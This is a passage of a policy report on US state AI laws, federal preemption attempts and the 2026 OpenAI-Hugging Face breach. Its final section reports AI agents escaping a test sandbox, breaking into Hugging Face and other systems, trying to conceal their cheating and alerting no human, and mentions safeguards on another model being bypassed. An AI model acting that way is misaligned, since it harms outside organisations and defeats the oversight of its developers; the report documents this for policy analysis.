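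Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Hugging Face breach happened that month, but it could not have prompted the bill, because both chambers had passed it in May.

So legislators in three states acted on expected harm, much as Cambridge's city council did with genetic engineering in 1976. Kingdon's account would not have required an accident either, because Wiener had a proposal ready, the veto led to a report that improved it, and a governor who had publicly accepted the problem would have found a second veto awkward.

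### Biased decisions in Colorado and New York City

Colorado's 2024 AI law addressed a different kind of harm, discrimination. It required companies that developed or used "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced it on 10 April 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. The text closely followed a Connecticut bill that failed that spring. Years of research on biased algorithms had worried legislators, and no single event explains the law's timing.

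Discrimination by software is also unlikely to produce a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It isn't sudden, and an applicant rejected by an algorithm usually never learns why. The victims are spread across many employers and lenders, so they have trouble finding each other, let alone organising.

The law never took effect in its original form. Polis had doubts when he signed it, and the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. In May 2026 he signed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027. The new law removes the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and covers only automated tools used in important decisions about people. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that companies no longer have to carry out impact assessments. According to *Colorado Legislature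 Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, people can still correct wrong personal data and sometimes ask for a human to reconsider a decision, but many industries are exempt and only the attorney general can sue.

Goodwin attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation. The state also faced a federal lawsuit over the original law. Rodriguez himself called that law "pretty aggressive" in an interview with CBS News (2026).

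California's SB 243 lost several provisions even though a bereaved mother campaigned for it, so Colorado's law may not have been weak just because no victims spoke for it. The two states differed more clearly in 2026, when Colorado cut back its discrimination rules in May and Newsom signed a stricter chatbot law for California in September.

New York City acted earlier and more narrowly than Colorado. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that screen candidates with certain software to get a yearly independent audit for racial and sex bias, publish a summary and tell candidates about the software. The closest thing to a triggering event was a Reuters report in October 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool because it marked down women's applications. A council member introduced the bill in February 2020, and it became law in December 2021.

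The city began enforcing the rule in July 2023. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, they found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, but employers also have wide freedom to decide that the law doesn't cover their tools. It is therefore impossible to tell from this count how many broke the law, which is a defect in a rule meant to make hiring more transparent.

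### What officials cited as reasons to act

Two studies give broader evidence of how much officials were thinking about accidents. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 AI strategy documents the federal government published between 2016 and 2020. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labelled over 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and events they mentioned. Schiff defined focusing events more broadly than Birkland did, counting technical advances, AI victories at games and moves by rival countries as well as scandals, disasters and protests.

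Forty documents mentioned at least one economic, technical or geopolitical event. Only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, and these made up about 4% of all the events mentioned. Elaine Herzberg's death and several wrongful arrests based on facial recognition happened in or near those years, but federal officials writing about AI strategy seldom mentioned cases like these.

No second person checked Schiff's labelling, and federal agencies' strategy documents would be expected to contain little about accidents. A senator influenced by meeting a victim's family would show it in a speech or a bill. Schiff accepts that accidents may have affected legislators or the public in ways these documents don't record.

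For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Of those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Legislators interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, and none from California did, so the percentages are only a rough guide. But the survey took place almost a year before ChatGPT appeared and well before the chatbot deaths, so some legislators were evidently willing to regulate AI before either.

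The researchers also studied how Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022. In Illinois, a 2019 bill on AI analysis of job interview videos passed its House committee without debate or witnesses. Colorado's 2021 law on insurance pricing set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups and passed on a party-line vote. Its 2022 law on facial recognition won some Republican support after six academics spoke or wrote in favour.

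Idaho's 2019 law let the public inspect the software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business would shrink if courts released more people without bail, was central to drafting the bill. An opponent called it a "solution in search of a problem". Some sceptical legislators became interested after a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions. Past harm from another programme therefore helped the bill, but an industry protecting its income had already helped draft it.

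Jacobson and colleagues were studying partisanship, not accidents. They looked only at bills that passed, so they could have missed accidents that led to failed bills.

There is little research yet on how AI laws spread from state to state. Jacobson and colleagues cite work by Parinandi and colleagues (2024), who found that economic conditions such as unemployment and inflation appeared to explain which states adopted AI laws, but single-party control of a state did not. The finding on party control matches what Shipan and Volden found for smoking. Brennen's counts suggest that federal pressure may also matter: 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier. But ten of the states without one were still in session, and they did not differ much by party from the states that had acted.

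### Matching laws to incidents

Brennen counts 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products among the 109 AI laws of early 2026. If all 14 were responses to the teenagers' deaths, about 13% of the laws came from those deaths. The actual share due to accidents could be lower, because some states may have been copying California and New York, or higher, because accidents may have influenced laws on other subjects.

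The dates help in judging whether an individual law came from an accident. The table covers nine laws with a fairly good public record, so it can't show what share of all AI laws came from accidents.

| Law | Incident linked to it | Date of incident | Bill introduced | Likely role of the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 118, on software for pretrial release | Lawsuit over a Medicaid algorithm | 2017 | 2019 | Small: it interested some doubters |
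| New York City Local Law 144, on hiring software | Report on Amazon's hiring tool | October 2018 | February 2020 | Little or none |
| New Hampshire's law on AI in political advertising | Fake Biden call (misuse) | January 2024 | Before the call | Probably helped the bill pass |
| California AB 1777, on driverless cars | Cruise crash | October 2023 | January 2024 | Some, but complaints about blocked fire engines came first |
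| Colorado's 2024 AI law | None | – | April 2024 | None |
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | Death of Sewell Setzer | February 2024 | January 2025 | Large |
| California SB 53, on frontier developers | None | – | January 2025, with the main duties added in July | None |
| New York RAISE Act, on frontier developers | None | – | March 2025 | None |
| Illinois SB 315, on frontier developers | None | – | January 2025 as a placeholder, with the AI text added in May 2026 | None |

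A search for named incidents can miss indirect effects. Hearing from bereaved parents may have made some legislators more willing to vote for any AI safety bill, and this is hard to rule out as one reason nobody in the Illinois House voted against SB 315.

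## How has the federal government tried to override state AI laws?

House Republicans first tried to stop the states from regulating AI in May 2025. No state had yet passed a safety law for frontier developers, and New York's law on companion chatbots was days old. No AI accident prompted the attempt, and its supporters objected mostly to a patchwork of state laws that they expected. Since then, supporters of preemption have tried a defence bill, an executive order, a lawsuit and several bills that would combine preemption with federal safety rules. None of those bills had become law by early December 2026.

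### The ten-year moratorium

President Trump's main budget bill, which the House passed by one vote on 22 May 2025, included a moratorium on state and local AI laws. For ten years, no state or local government could have enforced a law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Criminal laws and general laws that treated AI like any other technology would have stayed in force. New York City would have had to stop enforcing its audit requirement for hiring software, and Colorado could not have enforced its law on discrimination by AI systems.

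The moratorium would also have prevented states from enforcing many pending bills if they passed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill the three most significant recent state bills on frontier AI. California could still have passed SB 53 that September, but it could not have enforced the law until 2035.

Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, with support from technology investors and several large companies. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state AI bills. Supporters argued that the United States was competing with China, that hundreds of state bills could slow American companies down, and that Congress needed time to write a national rule. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium as too blunt.

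Republicans used the budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But under the Senate's Byrd rule, such a bill can't include provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a ban on state AI laws has little to do with the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee therefore tied the ban to money from the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. A state could refuse to comply with the moratorium if it was willing to lose that money.

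Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop the provision. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to keep her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and performers, but she abandoned it within about a day because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the opposition included state lawmakers, consumer advocates and some Republicans.

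Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests, because even Cruz voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. Democrats held 47 seats and needed only four Republicans to defeat it. I think it failed mainly because senators who worried about chatbots and children would have had to give up state protections without getting any federal ones.

### The defence bill

Republican leaders tried again that November, circulating new preemption language, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked at adding it to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to block over a single provision. Trump backed the idea, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

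However, a defence bill needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats could insist on leaving preemption out, and some Republicans still objected to it. Negotiators dropped preemption from the bill in early December. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preemption will require a bipartisan deal even with help from the president and the courts. The two failures of 2025 support this view.

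### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed his executive order on 11 December 2025, days after the attempt to override state AI laws through the defence bill failed. An executive order cannot void a state statute, so he directed federal agencies to pressure the states in several ways.

An executive order required the attorney general to set up a litigation task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The federal government can sue a state, but grounds for a suit are hard to find because Congress has passed no general AI statute that a state law could conflict with. The order suggested arguing that state laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations.

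The first of these arguments became harder to win in 2023. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. A state AI law is therefore not invalid merely because it changes how companies elsewhere build their models. A challenger would have a better chance against a law that treated out-of-state developers worse than local ones.

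The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the state AI laws it considered burdensome. States with "onerous" laws would become ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after paying to build broadband networks. The threat was substantial because about half of the programme's budget of over $42 billion was expected to be left over. But Congress had set the programme's conditions in 2021 without mentioning AI, so a state that lost money could argue that the department had no authority to add its own condition.

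MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that Commerce missed the deadline for its list, but that the threat to broadband money still led Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI bills that session. The missing list may have strengthened the threat, because legislators couldn't tell which bills were safe. Despite the threat, Idaho and Nebraska, both run by Republicans, passed chatbot laws in 2026, and Illinois passed its frontier law.

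The order also concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general federal ban on deceptive business practices. The administration reasoned that a state law against biased results could push a developer to alter accurate answers, and that giving customers altered answers would be deceptive. Under this theory, the state law would conflict with the federal ban. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comments on a draft policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme.

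The theory has a serious weakness even if some state laws require altered answers, because a company could probably comply with both state and federal law by telling customers how it adjusts its results. A policy statement also isn't a binding rule, so a court could ignore the FTC's reading.

Finally, the order asked White House officials to recommend legislation. On 20 March 2026 they published a framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. It wanted Congress to let states keep general child-protection laws, including those on AI-made images of child sexual abuse. This was a concession to the critics who had defeated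 the moratorium, but the framework offered little federal regulation of frontier AI in exchange for preempting state laws.

### The suits against Colorado

The order criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block that law, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one that imposes no duty to prevent discrimination.

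The administration thus got much of what it wanted without having to prove its case in court. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado's leaders had doubted the law long before anyone sued. A state that still supported its law might have defended it in court and won.

The draft the FTC published in July used Colorado's 2024 law as an example, although the state had replaced that law seven weeks earlier. By late November the administration had no court ruling supporting its theories. The suits may never produce one, because judges usually don't decide whether a repealed law was valid.

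Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, has opposed each of these steps, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can override state law without authority from Congress. The Supreme Court's precedents support him. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Court held that a federal agency may preempt state law only if Congress has given it that power. Congress has given the FTC no express power to preempt state AI laws. The administration can reply that its task force only asks courts to apply the Constitution and existing statutes. That is a fair defence of the task force, but it does not cover the FTC's draft or the new condition on broadband money.

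### The Great American AI Act

Until the spring of 2026, Trump administration officials had mostly dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), by a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, dates the change in the federal debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual skill at cyberattacks. The change began with the disclosure of a dangerous capability, not with an accident.

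On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered federal safety rules in return for preemption. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish their plans to manage catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

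Trahan's office listed some of the state laws that the draft would have preempted, including a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarks for AI-made content. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", though Roll Call noted that the draft didn't distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules. The draft would have left in place laws on how people use AI, including, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, those on companion chatbots.

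The federal duties did not exactly match the state ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so it could have covered more near misses. But the definition left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, which the state laws cover in some circumstances.

Safety groups objected mainly to the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for regulation into a ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but he also thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The preemption would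 have ended after three years unless Congress extended it, which partly addressed these objections. But three years is a long time in AI, and companies would have lobbied hard for an extension.

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on 23 July. The preemption clause of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, bars states and local governments from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

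- disclosure of how developers assess and manage catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification of that work
- reports to governments about safety or security incidents.

A savings clause protects general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on what state governments buy. California could probably keep its law on training data, which the June draft would have displaced, because that law isn't about catastrophic risk. It could probably also keep SB 53's whistleblower protections, which aren't in any of the three areas. But the new clause's preemption, though narrower, has no expiry date.

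It is unclear whether "new" refers to obligations that a state creates after the act passes, which would leave SB 53 in place, or to any obligations beyond the federal requirements, which would preempt most of it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that the clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A court would give more weight to the statute's words than to a sponsor's summary, so a developer and a state could easily litigate over the meaning of "new".

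The clause on incident reports could also apply more widely than its heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", suggests. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and isn't limited to frontier models. If a small company's medical software recommended dangerous doses, a state might be unable to make the company report it, even though the federal duty to report applies only to frontier developers. The state could still require a report from the hospital that used the software. Read literally, the clause might even stop California from requiring crash reports from Waymo, which both develops and operates its driving software. Judges could avoid these results by relying on the heading, but Congress could easily fix the wording first.

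California might also have to stop enforcing its disclosure rules months before the federal ones began. The preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a safety framework and arrange their first audit.

In exchange, the federal government would get stronger powers than any of the three states has. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days unless renewed. Violating either order could cost $10 million per day. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and to help enforce the federal duties.

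The bill would also cover some companies that the state laws largely leave out. A developer that spent $2 billion on AI over three years but earned $100 million would count as "large" under the federal bill but not under the state laws, which use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, it would generally preserve states' authority over how people deploy and use AI. This narrower approach is easier to defend than the June draft, because Congress would displace state rules mostly where it was imposing federal ones. By September, however, Congress had made little progress on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

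### Anthropic's draft

The federal proposals that followed varied widely in how much power they would give the government. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

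Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden state laws on frontier AI models but kept state child safety laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe, with harm thresholds like those in California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

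In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

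An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had promoted to federal and state lawmakers since June. A reasonable argument for involving a judge is that an administration could otherwise use a safety power to punish a company it disliked. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, thinks Anthropic was protecting itself after the executive branch had targeted it.

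But the draft did more than guard against abuse. It would have required the court to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but according to Calvin, it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The FRONTIER Act limits abuse in a more balanced way, through expiry dates, hearings and later court review. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that do AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

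### Bills that would keep stronger state laws

By November, the leading proposals had moved away from limiting how strict state rules could be. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. It calls for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act and override weaker ones.

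Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed the MONITOR Act. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called in September for independent monitors inside AI companies and warned that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Accidents, including the Hugging Face breach that July, therefore seem to have influenced the bill, or at least how Schiff argued for it.

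Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced another proposal on the same day as Trahan's summary, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The proposal appears to be the basis of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that none of these three proposals would override stronger state laws, and that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

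| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Main federal rules or powers |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Published safety plans |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no time limit | Safety plans, audits, incident reports and emergency orders |
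| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Frontier AI laws, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Outside evaluations, and court orders against a model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only weaker ones | Evaluations and power to block models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | No stronger ones | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | No stronger ones | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

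A federal floor would not end disputes over state law, because somebody would still have to decide which law protects people more. Suppose the federal rule required a brief incident report within 72 hours, while a state required a full investigation within 15 days. The federal deadline would be shorter, but the state would require more work. If developers had to comply with both, the federal act would give them no relief from the state rule, and if a court had to choose between them, the decision might take years.

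### How strong is the case for one national rule?

The White House's best argument is that developing a model is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. A developer trains a model once for the whole country. Federal agencies have classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that state emergency agencies mostly lack. Fifty separate systems, particularly for audits and incident reports, could cost a lot without making anybody safer.

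The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make a similar case for what *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes as a risk-based national framework. They can also argue that a bill has to offer companies something to become law, and that giving up three similar state laws would be a small loss compared with gaining federal power to stop a catastrophe anywhere in the country.

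Opponents of preemption answer the argument for uniformity well by pointing out that the three states' frontier laws already nearly match and partly accept equivalent federal standards. Their main worry is that the federal rule will be weak or become outdated. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it displaces.

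The 2025 moratorium clearly failed that test. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably pass it for frontier models, if the Commerce Department used its powers and Congress closed the gap before the federal duties began. It would do worse for accidents with smaller models, because it might displace state reporting rules without replacing them. I think Anthropic's leaked draft fails the test, because it would give the federal government a power that is hard to use and take away other ways of stopping a model.

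For frontier AI, I find the case for a common federal format for audits and incident reports convincing. The case for a permanent ceiling on safety requirements is much weaker, because nobody knows yet what those requirements should be.

### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Companies and investors also tried to influence who would vote on these bills. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants a single national framework, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Targeting him gave other state legislators a reason to hesitate before sponsoring an AI safety bill, whether or not the spending defeated him.

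Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger protections. Calvin and other critics of Anthropic's October draft could therefore hold the company to that standard.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). AI was rarely the main campaign issue, so the result doesn't show how voters view preemption, but it changes which bills the House and Senate are likely to consider. Trahan's party will control the House from January 2027, and she released the plan for a federal floor 16 days after the election. The June advertisements against her may also have contributed to her change of position, or objections to her earlier drafts may have persuaded her.

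Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, which neither party will have on its own, so a bill that bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones will need Democratic votes. Trump has demanded a single federal standard and can veto a bill that lets states set stricter rules. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

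## What did the 2026 OpenAI breach of Hugging Face change?

California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws before anyone had seen a frontier model attack an outside company on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's models, acting on their own, breached Hugging Face, which hosts over a million AI models and datasets. The breach is the closest test so far of whether an accident changes the rules for frontier developers. It led to investigations within weeks and gave new arguments to people who already wanted federal safety rules. But several of the proposals that followed were under way before the breach, and Congress had passed none of them by early December.

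### The attack and the disclosures

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards and ran them in an environment that should have had no direct internet access. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien call this the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and attacking it from start to finish against its developer's intentions.

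The attack lasted about three days, but the trouble had started in May. The dates below come from that memo, the companies' announcements and a letter to OpenAI from Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI agents first get past the company's internet restrictions |
| 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity, but the tests continue |
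| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 18 or 19 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its models escaped |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models got into three organisations' systems |
| 5 August | Meta discloses a similar attack by one of its models |
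| 25 September | OpenAI discloses that its agents had used federal agency websites in unexpected ways |

The direct damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials, but no tampering with public models. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its models had also got into four accounts on other services.

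The scale of the operation, which became public slowly, was more alarming than the damage. Chris Painter, who leads METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. Roughly 1,200 of them had shared a message board, and about 700 had taken part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter also testified that agents had spent days trying to conceal how they cheated (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Casar pointed out that none of the agents had alerted a human.

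The other companies' accidents came to light partly because of OpenAI's. Anthropic responded to the news by reviewing its own tests, more than 141,000 runs according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet, so its models, unlike OpenAI's, hadn't needed to break out.

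In September, CBS News reported that OpenAI's agents had read public information from the federal websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and that OpenAI had found no sign of a compromise at the commission (*OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, 2026). *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also describes an attempted intrusion.

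OpenAI changed some of its own practices before any government required it to. It paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) and announced new security protocols. These steps were voluntary, so OpenAI could reverse them.

### Letters, bills and lawsuits

Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI to be able to shut down, slow or suspend models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop, and to report serious safety incidents to the federal government. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown if, for example, a model tried to evade shutdown orders, or an incident killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million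 in damage. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Lieu's office, gives the maximum penalty as $20 million a day.

Other members of Congress asked questions first. On 31 July the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing, in a letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta on 7 August. On 10 August Rep. Casar's office (2026) released a letter in which 29 House Democrats asked OpenAI 23 questions and called for hearings. OpenAI answered on 31 August. Casar called the answer "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released its logs or counted how often its models had reached the internet without permission.

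In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation on 10 September, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced a bill that week to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reports that lawmakers appeared to be responding to Jacob Coxon as well as to the breach. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had announced his resignation that Tuesday and accused the AI companies of putting competition ahead of safety. Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify.

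State attorneys general had powers that the members of Congress who wrote letters lacked. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama, one of the 15, then opened its own investigation (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

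California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated OpenAI, subpoenaed it and sued it on 16 November. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate monitoring and safeguards. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI provided little beyond public material in response to the subpoenas. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI in September under California's law on unauthorised computer access. OpenAI called that suit "completely without merit".

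State legislators did less than one might expect. On 4 September the main sponsors of the three state frontier laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on the leading AI companies to agree on a safety pact. The companies would negotiate the terms together, and outsiders would verify compliance. The legislators wrote that they did not see the pact as a replacement for law, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

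A more mundane explanation is the legislative calendar. California's legislature had finished its session four days earlier, and the regular sessions in New York and Illinois had ended before the breach. Most states that want to respond with a new statute will have to wait until 2027. So the breach has not yet added to the patchwork of state laws, and it is too early to tell whether it will.

### What was already under way

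The federal government had started to worry about frontier models three months before the breach. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company said it could not safely release it widely. Mythos had not harmed anyone, but the announcement alarmed national security officials and financial regulators, according to Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

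In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Days later, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, the version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, after Amazon found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, including its own staff, for about two weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to delay the wider release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that later attacked Hugging Face.

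A disclosure and a flaw in a product's safeguards had therefore already moved a reluctant administration to block frontier models, if only briefly.

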